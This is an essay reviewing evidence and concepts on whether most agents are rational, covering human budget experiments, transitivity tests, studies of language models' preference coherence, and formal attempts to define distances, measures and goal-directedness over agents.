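In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) gave a test of this kind to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a computer drew a budget line at random and the subject divided points between two accounts. Each account had an even chance of being the one that counted. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid the subject €0.25 for each point in the account that counted.

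With 25 budgets, the test is demanding. If the two lines in the table came up 12 and 13 times, nearly 99% of uniform shoppers would fail, with an average CCEI of about 0.66. Real people's consistency varied a good deal. People with higher incomes and more education were more consistent, as were younger people. People whose consistency was one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19% more household wealth, even when compared with people of similar income, education and occupation. This suggests that the test measures something that matters outside the laboratory, though it doesn't prove that consistency makes people richer.

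Few people pass a long test. *GARP-EFM* (2026) analyses an experiment in which 154 people each chose from 50 budgets, and 20 (13%) satisfied GARP. If each line in the table came up 25 times, about 1 in 13,000 uniform shoppers would pass. The experiment used different budgets, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large. Though most participants were irrational by the exact test, as a group they were far more consistent than random shoppers.

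According to Choi and colleagues, people may fail a consistency test because they slip with the mouse, miscalculate, or use a rule of thumb that happens to produce contradictions. Something the experimenter can't see, such as a changing reference point, may also affect what they want. A subject can also pass because she finds the problem confusing and always splits the points evenly. Her choices are perfectly consistent, but they may not reflect what she would want if she understood the problem.

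### When the same person answers differently

Budget tests usually record one choice from each budget. People often change their answers when psychologists ask the same question many times, which makes it harder to say what counts as a contradiction. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that researchers have often mistaken changing preferences for cyclic ones.

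In their example, a student offers his advisor a choice of two meeting places at a time. She picks the alumni center over the library two thirds of the time, and she picks the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni center just as often. She always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching, and she teaches in three different buildings, so on any given day she has an ordering. The cycle appears only when her choices are combined across days, as it does in Condorcet's paradox when voters' rankings are combined.

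One common test, weak stochastic transitivity, requires that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also choose A over C at least half the time. The advisor fails this test. Regenwetter and colleagues propose testing instead whether some mixture of orderings could produce the observed proportions of choices.

For three options, we can add up how often a person picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Every ordering agrees with one or two of these preferences, so the three proportions must add up to between 1 and 2 for any mixture of orderings. The advisor's proportions add up to exactly 2, so she passes. Another advisor might pick A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90%, and C over A 30%. Her total is 2.1, so she fails, even though her majority choices form an ordering.

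Random choosers can also show how demanding these tests are. The three proportions define a point in a cube. Weak stochastic transitivity rules out two of the cube's eight equal parts, leaving 75%, the same share that Manheim found for preferences between three items. The mixture test removes a pyramid with a sixth of the cube's volume from each of two opposite corners, leaving 67%. Neither test is hard to pass with three options, but with five, weak stochastic transitivity allows only 12% of the space, and Regenwetter and colleagues report that the mixture test allows less.

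They applied the mixture test to 107 data sets from earlier studies, many of them designed to find intransitive choices. Twelve data sets fell outside the allowed region. Four of those did so by a statistically significant amount, which is about as many as chance would produce if everyone had orderings. If the proportions had been scattered uniformly over the space, at least a third of the data sets, or about 36, would have fallen outside.

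But these data sets pool the answers of many people, so they show only that a population of people with orderings could have produced them. The best-known evidence about individuals comes from Amos Tversky, who in 1969 had eight students choose between pairs of gambles from a set of five, presenting each pair 20 times. He concluded that people can be intransitive. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne later found that only one of his violations of weak stochastic transitivity was statistically significant, but a later Bayesian analysis supported Tversky's conclusion.

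Passing the mixture test doesn't show that someone has stable preferences. An agent that tosses a coin for every question picks each option half the time, so its three proportions add up to 1.5, the middle of the allowed range. An agent that shuffles the options into a new ordering before every question gives the same proportions, so the test can't distinguish an agent that always has an ordering from one that never does.

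To tell the shuffler from the coin-tosser, we would need to know which answers came from the same state of mind. If the shuffler kept one ordering for a whole session, its answers would never form a cycle, while the coin-tosser's would form one a quarter of the time. The mixture test does not use such patterns because, as Birnbaum (2011) notes in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, it assumes that the person draws a new preference at each choice.

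Counting cycles has a similar weakness. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that several random ways of choosing between three options usually produce transitive choices. Seeing only a few cycles therefore doesn't prove that a person has a fixed ordering and occasionally makes mistakes.

### Language models and budgets

Language models are convenient subjects because researchers can ask them thousands of questions cheaply. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget problems about risk, time, sharing with others, and food. The model's average CCEI was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than that of people in comparable experiments and well above what random shoppers achieve on a long test, though the problems involved only two goods and fairly few budgets. Later work found that models satisfied GARP substantially less often when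 prompts gave them a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its risk. When a model preferred A to B and B to C, they checked how often it also preferred A to C. The lowest score was 0.857, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and four models scored a perfect 1. An agent that tossed a coin for each pair would score about 0.5.

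The models were less steady in other ways. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means choosing each equally often, usually because they favoured whichever came first. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the others also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ordering is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not. Each portfolio had only two numbers, which may have made an ordering easy to find.

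*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) compares language models' answers to different kinds of question. The models read a description of what someone wants, then judge items one at a time and also choose between pairs of items offered at listed prices. If the judgments came from a single set of dollar values, a model would choose whichever offer had the larger difference between value and price. The paper reports that the answers don't fit together this way. A test with only one kind of question could miss the inconsistency, since each set of answers might be consistent by itself.

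### Utility Engineering

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious claim about the preferences of language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented these outcomes in pairs to 23 models and made them choose one from each pair, swapping the order to cancel out any habit of picking the first. They then fitted a score to each outcome and checked how well the scores predicted the choices.

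Larger models had more definite preferences and fewer cycles. In the largest, less than 1% of triples were cyclic, compared with 25% for an agent that chooses by tossing a coin. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models develop coherent value systems as they grow.

Even these models would probably fail Manheim's strict test. 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so if 1% of the triples were cyclic, a model would have about 207,000 cycles. But it would still score about 0.96 on Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence, while random preferences over 500 items score less than 0.01 on average. In this respect, the models resemble the agent that makes mistakes mainly when comparing similar items.

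Critics have asked whether the ordering belongs to the model or comes from how the question was asked. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models similar choices as if the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across more than 1.2 million choices, the task affected what the models chose far more than rewording the question did.

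With 50 outcomes, the ranking stayed broadly the same across tasks, but the rates at which models traded one outcome against another changed by a median factor of 2.47. A model that treated one life in one region as worth two in another when writing an essay might treat it as worth about five when writing a Reddit post. Someone who could move the model between tasks might be able to exploit this, as with the shopper and the candy bar. Whether this makes the model irrational depends on whether we count the same outcome as the same option in both tasks.

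In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found inconsistencies even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same. They asked seven models to compare 50 items in each of four categories: jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations, and the half-lives of isotopes. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete. Statistical tests ruled out a single ordering with independent random noise as the explanation for the inconsistencies.

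Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several orderings and that a different one may decide each answer, as with the advisor. A mixture of orderings often predicted the choices better than a single one. Describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices in the moral dilemmas took the equivalent of nearly five orderings, while describing Gemma 4 31B's took one. People's pooled answers took two or three.

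They read the result as a sign that models hold several sets of values, but some of their own data doesn't fit this reading well. OLMo 3 7B needed almost five orderings for city populations, where there is one right answer that doesn't depend on values. The extra orderings there may reflect different ways of guessing. Both Gemma models needed only one ordering for populations and half-lives but also violated the single-ordering test, so a mixture can't explain every case.

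Another criticism is that a consistent ranking need not affect what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that the rankings of seven models were coherent. Scores fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94.4% of the others. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition and told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked this outcome high in half the cases and low in the other half.

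Promising the models a higher-ranked outcome made almost no difference to the quality of their work. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for the higher-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better, since work they did when urged to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. They also did worse when the sponsor's cause was harmful.

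This is good evidence that the rankings don't motivate models to write better, but it covers only one kind of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite another study in which models' preferences matched what they refused to do and what they advised about donations. Even so, these models have consistent preferences and, at least in their writing, do little to satisfy them.

### The "hot mess" studies

The opposite claim, that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, began with an essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who called humans a "hot mess" of inconsistent and self-undermining behaviour. Sohl-Dickstein asked one group of people to rank AI models, humans, other living things and organisations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. The entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the second. The survey measured only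 people's impressions, but most of the later evidence comes from observing AI models directly.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions at least 30 times each and split their errors into bias and variance. Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. They define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0.

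In tests on science questions, programming and safety, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but, if anything, less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a minimum. As the size of these networks increased, their bias fell faster than their variance.

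The error-incoherence measure used by Hägele and colleagues is far from ordinary coherence, since a nearly perfect model can count as less coherent than one that guesses at random. In the version based on squared error, one of several they use, a model that guesses uniformly on a multiple-choice question scores exactly 50%, however many options there are. A model that gets a four-option question right 97% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three options scores 98%.

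*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM, similarly objects that a model whose tiny errors are almost all variance would count as highly incoherent, and a rock as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that in most experiments coherence stayed the same or improved as models grew. One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, that "cross-sample error-consistency" was more exact, and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein defended the general approach, expecting simple measurements to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

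*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about longer reasoning. Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question to rule out the explanation that hard questions simply take longer. But a long argument can make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering.

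*The Hot Mess of AI* also makes a version of Manheim's claim. It says that systems that act as optimisers of a fixed loss are "measure zero in the space of all dynamical systems" (systems whose state changes over time according to some rule), but it doesn't specify a measure. RobertM answers with a passage written by Claude Opus 4.5, which points out that the systems that produce grammatical English also have measure zero, and that training doesn't pick systems at random from this space. Carlsmith's critics made the same reply about schemers, and it works here too, because language models do write grammatical English.

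### Sampling what optimisation produces

In *Most Minds are Irrational*, Manheim suggests avoiding random agents by considering only agents that some optimisation process produced. Such a sample would contain many more competent agents than a random one, because training selects for high scores. But Manheim calls this "textbook Goodharting". Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target, and here we might mistake an easily specified score for people's actual goal. He thinks doing it properly would mean formalising large parts of learning theory.

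Buchanan and Foster give a small example of his worry. They trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two different attitudes to risk, one nearly indifferent to it and one more cautious, and each version's choices closely matched its target. Each was trained towards a definite utility function, but they can't both be right for the same client, and a consistency test would not reveal which one had the wrong goal.

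Hägele and colleagues allow for the same problem by dividing bias into how far a model's behaviour departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what its designers intended. They think the second part was small in their experiments, where the right answers were mostly known, but nobody has a list of right answers for the cases Manheim worries about.

Optimisation also doesn't determine how much weight to give each agent it produces. A sample of trained models reflects which scores developers chose, how many models they trained and which ones they released. If developers began to train for consistency, a larger share of the sample would be rational, although the space of possible agents would not change.

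### What to count

We could try to avoid this by taking a census of existing agents. But Manheim asks how many "meaningfully distinct" agents there are, and we would have to answer that question before we could calculate a percentage.

Suppose a town has 100 people, 13 of whom would pass a long GARP test, and ten AI models, one of which would pass. If we count each person and each model once, 14 of 110 agents are rational, or 13%. If we instead count humans as one kind of agent and each model as another, and judge humans by a typical person, who would fail, one of 11 is rational, or 9%. If the model that passes has 1,000 copies running and the others have ten each, and we count every person and every copy, 1,013 of 1,190 agents are rational, or 85%.

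Which count is best depends on what we want to know. To predict whether the next agent we deal with will be consistent, we should count running copies, and probably give more weight to the busiest ones. For studying how agents can differ, a thousand copies of one model are hardly better than one, since they all follow the same policy. Counting species makes sense for questions about evolution, but it gives eight billion people the same weight as one rare species of beetle.

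In those examples, the unit changes only how much weight each agent gets, but it can also change which agents are rational. The advisor has an ordering on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday if we treat her as three agents, but her preferences form a cycle if we treat her as one agent and go by her majority choices. A language model might likewise be consistent within each task but inconsistent across tasks, so it could count as many rational agents or as a single irrational one.

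Organisations raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Sohl-Dickstein's survey ranked them alongside individual people, so a census based on its list would count both a company and everyone who works there. If three people each have transitive preferences but form a committee whose votes are cyclic, as can happen, the census would count three rational agents and one irrational one.

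## Whether deconfusion work can make the claim precise

Deciding what counts as one agent is a problem of definition, so more data about people and models won't settle it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, calls research on such problems deconfusion. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) describes it as enabling people to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

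Soares's main example is infinity. At ten, he couldn't understand how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty, he was no better at mathematics than they had been, but he was no longer confused, because he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since worked out. Similarly, Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams about electromagnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell later turned them into a few lines of equations that others could learn.

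One example of deconfusion is MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Soares valued it because a few years earlier MIRI's researchers couldn't write down any theory of how to do this, though he didn't expect engineers to use it. He also admitted that he still had to be careful not to talk nonsense when explaining "optimization".

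Abram Demski notes in *Deconfusion* (2021) that "deconfusion" has a narrow sense, a branch of AI alignment research, and a broad sense that covers any subject. Manheim's question fits the broad sense better, since he considers it only indirectly related to safety. It is a good candidate for deconfusion because two people could agree on every fact about every agent and still disagree about whether most minds are irrational, if one counts tables of choices and the other counts programs.

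### What Manheim asks for

*Most Minds are Irrational* ends with open questions. Manheim asks how many meaningfully distinct agents exist, whether there is a useful distance between them, how dense the rational ones are, and how the agents a given training process can produce relate to agents in general.

He wonders whether the number of agents is countably infinite, meaning that one could list them all, or uncountably infinite, and whether physics limits it. Each answer is right for some definition of an agent. There are countably many programs, but uncountably many policies for an endless series of situations. A neural network with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 2^(128 billion) possible settings, and any machine with limited memory also has a finite number. None of these totals determines what share of the agents are rational.

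A set of agents can be dense, meaning that every agent has members of the set arbitrarily close to it, and still have measure zero. Suppose agents face an endless series of situations with two actions in each, one of them best, and the distance between two agents is 1/2^n if they first differ in situation n. Take an agent that is always wrong. Another agent could copy its first 1,000 choices and then always choose correctly. The second agent makes only 1,000 mistakes, yet its distance from the first is 1/2^1001. Copying more choices would bring it closer still, and the same method works for any starting agent. So agents that make finitely many mistakes are dense, even though they have measure zero if coin flips decide the choices.

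This is also a problem for coherent extrapolated volition. Manheim hopes that a distance between agents would let us find the rational agent nearest to a given person. In this example, if a rational agent is one that makes only finitely many mistakes, the agent that is always wrong has no nearest rational agent, because for any rational agent there is another that is closer.

Manheim also asks whether the space is complete, meaning that whenever a sequence of agents gets closer and closer together, the agent they approach is also in the space. The space of all policies is complete under this distance, but the space of computable policies is not, because a sequence of programs can match an uncomputable policy for ever longer stretches.

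### His distance between preferences

Manheim mentions two easy ways to define distance and rejects both. If any two different agents are at distance 1, every rational agent is equally close to an irrational one. If distance is the difference between two agents' scores on some task, agents that behave very differently but score the same are at distance 0.

For agents that consist of preferences between items, he tentatively proposes a more informative distance. We count how many items rank above each item, treating every item in a cycle as above all the others in that cycle. The distance between two agents is the sum of the differences between their counts for each item.

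If an agent ranks three items in the order A, B, C, the number of items above each is 0, 1 and 2. The other five orderings have the same counts in a different arrangement. In a cycle, each item has the other two above it, so the counts are 2, 2 and 2. The differences from any ordering are 2, 1 and 0, so a cycle is at a total distance of 3 from all six orderings.

The opposite cycle also has counts of 2, 2 and 2, so the two cycles are at distance zero from each other, although they disagree about every pair. Manheim's rule is therefore not a metric, although he calls it one, because a metric must put different agents at a distance greater than zero. He checks only that distances are never negative, that they are the same in both directions, that identical orders are at distance zero, and that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

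Counting the pairs of options on which two agents disagree gives a metric. The table compares the two rules, starting from the agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

| Distance from this cycle to | Manheim's rule | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|
| The orderings ABC, BCA and CAB | 3 | 1 |
| The orderings ACB, BAC and CBA | 3 | 2 |
| The opposite cycle | 0 | 3 |

The problem grows with the number of items. With ten items, about 96% of all sets of strict preferences contain a cycle that runs through every item. Because of the cycle, every item has the other nine above it, so Manheim's rule puts all these sets at distance zero from one another and at distance 45 from each of the 3.6 million orderings. For nearly all of his agents, the rule can't identify a nearest rational agent, or even distinguish an ordering that respects most of the agent's choices from one that reverses them.

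We could accept this and say that agents at distance zero are not meaningfully distinct. For ten items, that leaves about 11.9 million distinct agents, of which 3.6 million are orderings. If we weight each distinct agent equally, 30% are rational, compared with 1 in 10 million when we count every set of preferences separately. So the answer to Manheim's question about distinct agents can change the rational share by a factor of about three million.

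Counting the pairs that differ avoids this, and the distance to the nearest ordering is then Slater's measure of inconsistency. But the nearest ordering may not be unique. A person with the cycle in the table is equally close to ABC, BCA and CAB, each of which ranks a different option first. Extrapolating her preferences would require some other reason for choosing one of them.

### When a distance gives a measure

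Kosoy pointed out that Manheim needs a measure, not a metric. However, a metric can single out a measure if we add a requirement that links distance to size. For example, we can require that all balls of the same radius have the same weight, where a ball is the set of agents within a given distance of some agent. Under mild conditions, provably at most one probability measure satisfies this requirement.

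In the earlier example, agents face an endless series of two-way choices. The agents within a certain distance of a given agent are those that share its first n choices. There are 2^n such groups, so each must have weight 1/2^n, the same weight that fair coin flips would give it. Likewise, if distance is the number of pairs on which preferences differ, a small enough ball around any set of preferences contains only that set. All sets must then have equal weight, which gives Manheim's original count.

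On other spaces, no probability measure satisfies the requirement. If every two different programs are at distance 1, all programs must have the same weight, which is impossible on an infinite list. No measure satisfies the requirement on a line segment either, because points at the ends have neighbours on only one side.

Even when this works, it only replaces the choice of a measure with the choice of a metric. That may be progress, since people might find it easier to agree on which agents are similar than on how common each kind should be. But someone who doubts that coin flips are a fair way to generate preferences has no reason to trust a metric that leads to the same measure.

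### Agents that behave alike

Manheim reports that Kosoy has also speculated about a complexity measure based on bisimulation, but he doesn't understand the idea well enough to know what it would mean. Two systems are bisimilar if we can match up their states so that matched states look the same from outside, and the same input always takes matched states to matched states. For example, one lamp might switch between two states, on and off, when someone presses a button. Another might count presses from 0 to 3, return to 0 on the next press, and light up at odd numbers. The lamps are bisimilar because we can match 0 and 2 with "off" and 1 and 3 with "on".

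Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024) use a related equivalence to describe when a robot's internal structure mirrors that of its environment. Bisimulation could help Manheim define distinct agents, since two chess programs that always play the same moves would count as one.

Deconfusion work would not settle how much weight each distinct agent should have. Suppose a lamp has a button and two internal states, and always starts in the first. For each state, its design specifies whether the light is on and which state a press leads to. There are 16 possible designs, and in 12 of them (75%) the light never changes. But the 16 designs produce only six behaviours: always on, always off, two that alternate with each press, and two that change on the first press and then stay the same. The light never changes in two of the six, or a third. The same difference arises between choosing a neural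 network's weights at random and choosing its function at random.

Bisimulation is also all or nothing. Two chess programs that play differently in a single position are not bisimilar, so the idea must be extended before it can give a useful distance. One possible distance is the length of the shortest program that translates one agent's behaviour into the other's, but that length would depend on the choice of universal machine.

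Another limitation is that bisimulation ignores how an agent works. It would treat Shannon's dictionary as equivalent to a chess program that searches every continuation, if both always chose the same perfect move. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* asks when the systems in a given class that behave like agents also have the structure of agents. The project behind the post was too short to find and prove a theorem. Dovetail, an agent-foundations group, writes in *Agent structure problem* that it expects an answer to clear up a fair amount of confusion about agents and optimisation.

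Manheim asks a similar question about trainable agents, since training also selects systems by their behaviour. He asks how distance in the space relates to training loss, the error that training tries to reduce. The relation can be very loose, because agents that do equally well in training can still differ on pairs it never tested. If training covers only the nine neighbouring pairs in a ranking of ten items, there are about 69 billion ways to fill in the other 36 pairs, and only one of them gives an ordering.

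### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Other researchers have tried to score individual agents, as in Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence and uniform reward sampling. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes another score, maximum entropy goal-directedness. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

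To calculate the score for a known goal, we consider every level of success an agent could have at that goal and find, for each level, the policy that reaches it while otherwise choosing as randomly as possible. These policies are the predictions that the goal supports without further assumptions. The score is how much better the best of them predicts the agent's actual choices than uniform random choice does.

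In one of the paper's examples, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at either the left or the right end. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. A model that predicts this rate assigns the mouse's choices an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

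Doubling every utility doesn't change the score. An agent that can't affect its supposed goal always scores zero. An agent that reliably fails scores as high as one that reliably succeeds, because neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could be made negative when an agent does worse than chance.

They tested the score in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they extended the goal from one square to four, since more policies then do well and success is weaker evidence of purpose. But when they let the program search for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the best policy headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked like an agent that wanted only those.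 Rajcic and Søgaard describe this ambiguity between a goal and a more detailed version of it.

The score depends heavily on which variables could be the goal. A mouse in the corridor can follow any of four fixed rules, and we can calculate each rule's score for two possible targets.

| Rule | Target: getting the cheese or not | Target: ending up left or right |
|---|---|---|
| Always go towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
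| Always go away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always go left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always go right | 0 | 0.69 |

If we weight the four rules equally, half of them get the highest possible score for each target, but not the same half. Maximum entropy goal-directedness therefore scores one agent relative to a chosen set of variables. It doesn't supply a measure over agents, so we have to weight the rules ourselves before we can say how common high scores are.

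The score has a built-in measure because it compares every agent with uniform random choice. A perfect 40-move game of chess therefore scores about 196 bits if random players choose among 30 legal moves on each turn, and about 399 bits if they can also attempt illegal ones.

The difference between two policies' scores wouldn't be a good measure of the distance between them either. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if they choose differently at the start and then spend their time in different places. They suggest that examining a network's internals might avoid such problems, but they consider those methods still immature.

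### Agency and frames of reference

The dependence on variables may be unavoidable. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether something is an agent depends on the reference frame, just as its speed does. Under the definition they use, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these properties depends on a prior choice.

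One of their examples for boundaries comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. For goals, they mention a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°, which we could describe as having that as its goal. A fixed rule that maps inputs to outputs counts as adaptive if adapting only requires the output to change, but not if it requires the rule itself to change.

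Whether an agent is rational can depend on where we draw the boundary between it and its environment. Suppose a machine compares three items by tossing a coin for each pair. If the coin is part of the machine, the machine's preferences form a cycle a quarter of the time. If the coin is part of the environment, the machine always achieves the goal of obeying the coin.

This is a reason to doubt that any score or measure is unique, because the frame affects both what the agents are and how well they do. But Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They don't define reference frames mathematically or prove that agency depends on them, and they leave open how to choose a frame. Physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and some physical quantities are the same in every frame, but nobody has yet found equivalents for agency.

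Some frames may still be better than others. In the discussion under *We are confused about agency*, a post about the culture of agent foundations, one commenter argued that separate agents exist only in our descriptions of the world. Another replied that the division between a chair and the floor under it is natural, because the bonds within each are much stronger than those between them. Likewise, when two people exchange comments, far more information flows within each person's brain than between them. That seems a good reason to treat two people as two agents, although it is less helpful for a company and its staff.

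### A score for optimisation

Suppose we settle on a frame and want to score how strongly an agent pushes events towards its goal. We know how likely each outcome is both if the agent does nothing and if it acts, and the goal gives each outcome a utility.

Some requirements for the score seem natural. Small changes in the inputs should change it only slightly. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, should not change it. The score should be zero if the agent leaves expected utility unchanged, and should otherwise rise with expected utility. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two plans should get the average of their scores.

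The only scores that meet all these requirements are the gain in expected utility multiplied by a positive factor, which can depend on the goal and on what would happen without the agent. The rule about averages means that the score is a weighted sum of the probabilities of the outcomes. Since it must also rank plans by expected utility, it can differ from expected utility only in its scale and starting point. The requirement about zero fixes the starting point, so only the scale can vary.

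So the requirements are consistent, but a score for optimisation that meets them adds no information beyond expected utility. They also leave the factor largely undetermined. If one agent raises its chance of winning a game from 10% to 60% and another warms a room by five degrees, the requirements don't determine which is the stronger optimiser. We can rank agents that share a goal and a starting point, but ranking agents with different goals requires a further choice.

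Dropping the rule about averages allows more interesting scores. One such score is the smallest change in the probabilities that achieves a result at least as good as the agent's. If we measure that change by relative entropy, and only one of four equally likely outcomes is good, an agent that guarantees the good outcome scores 2 bits. An agent that raises its chance to one half scores 0.21 bits. The rule about averages would give the second agent 0.67 bits, because it does as well as an agent that guarantees success a third of the time and otherwise does nothing.

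Someone could also reject the requirement that the score rise with expected utility. Robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it may take more skill than getting a menial job, even if the job pays better. Whether the robber is the stronger optimiser depends on whether the score measures difficulty or success. All this is a reason to doubt that an agent has a unique score, but it has no direct bearing on how common such agents are.

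### Like physics or like biology

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether such concepts can become as exact as those of physics. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can describe momentum with simple equations. Fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can calculate it from a few basic traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its environment. Ngo was sceptical of the view when he named it but has since adopted something close to it.

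*We are confused about agency* leans towards the comparison with biology. It accepts that people are confused about particular things, such as how an AI system could reliably let others correct it. But it argues, with about 65% confidence, that "confused" is the wrong word for people's general understanding of agency. Statistics, economics, game theory and other fields already share many useful concepts. Agency may take many forms, as life does, with some common principles but no single neat theory. On this view, researchers who care about safety should work on the narrower problems.

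One commenter replied that physicists before Einstein could have defended their ideas of space and time in the same way. Their equations worked too, but the few results that didn't fit were clues to a better theory. The author answered that most scientific progress doesn't look like relativity, and that there is no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. Another commenter thought biology supports the opposite conclusion. Biologists after Linnaeus had a good system for classifying species and may have felt they understood their subject, but still lacked the theory of evolution.

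Neither analogy settles the matter, because we know how relativity and evolution turned out but not how work on agency will. Manheim's claim is also an especially demanding test for the optimists. A theory of ideal agents might define rationality, but Manheim also needs an account of everything that falls short of it. MacDermott (2023), in *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, distinguishes work on ideal agents from work on the agents we actually meet, and asks whether models of the latter should be accurate, like those of physics, or a rough guide, like those of economics. He adds in a comment that building a perfect chess program is a different task from summarising how an arbitrary program plays.

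A rough concept of agency is enough for many purposes, but not for calculating a proportion. *We are confused about agency* considers whether each of about twenty things is an agent. It includes ant swarms and Amazon, excludes evolution, calls a thermostat a very weak agent or none at all, and says that treating the United Kingdom as an agent is only sometimes useful. It describes agents as a loose cluster with no sharp definition. If that is right, Manheim wants to compare the rational agents with a total that has no definite boundary.

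Soares's own example, Cantor's work on infinite sets, suggests what success might look like. Cantor made the size of infinite sets precise, and by his definition there are as many squares as whole numbers, because each number pairs with its own square. The share of squares among the first n numbers approaches zero as n grows. Both statements are exact and compatible because they describe different properties, so mathematicians never had to decide which one gave the real size of the set of squares. Similarly, rational and irrational programs can be equally numerous in Cantor's sense, whatever share of the weight each group has.
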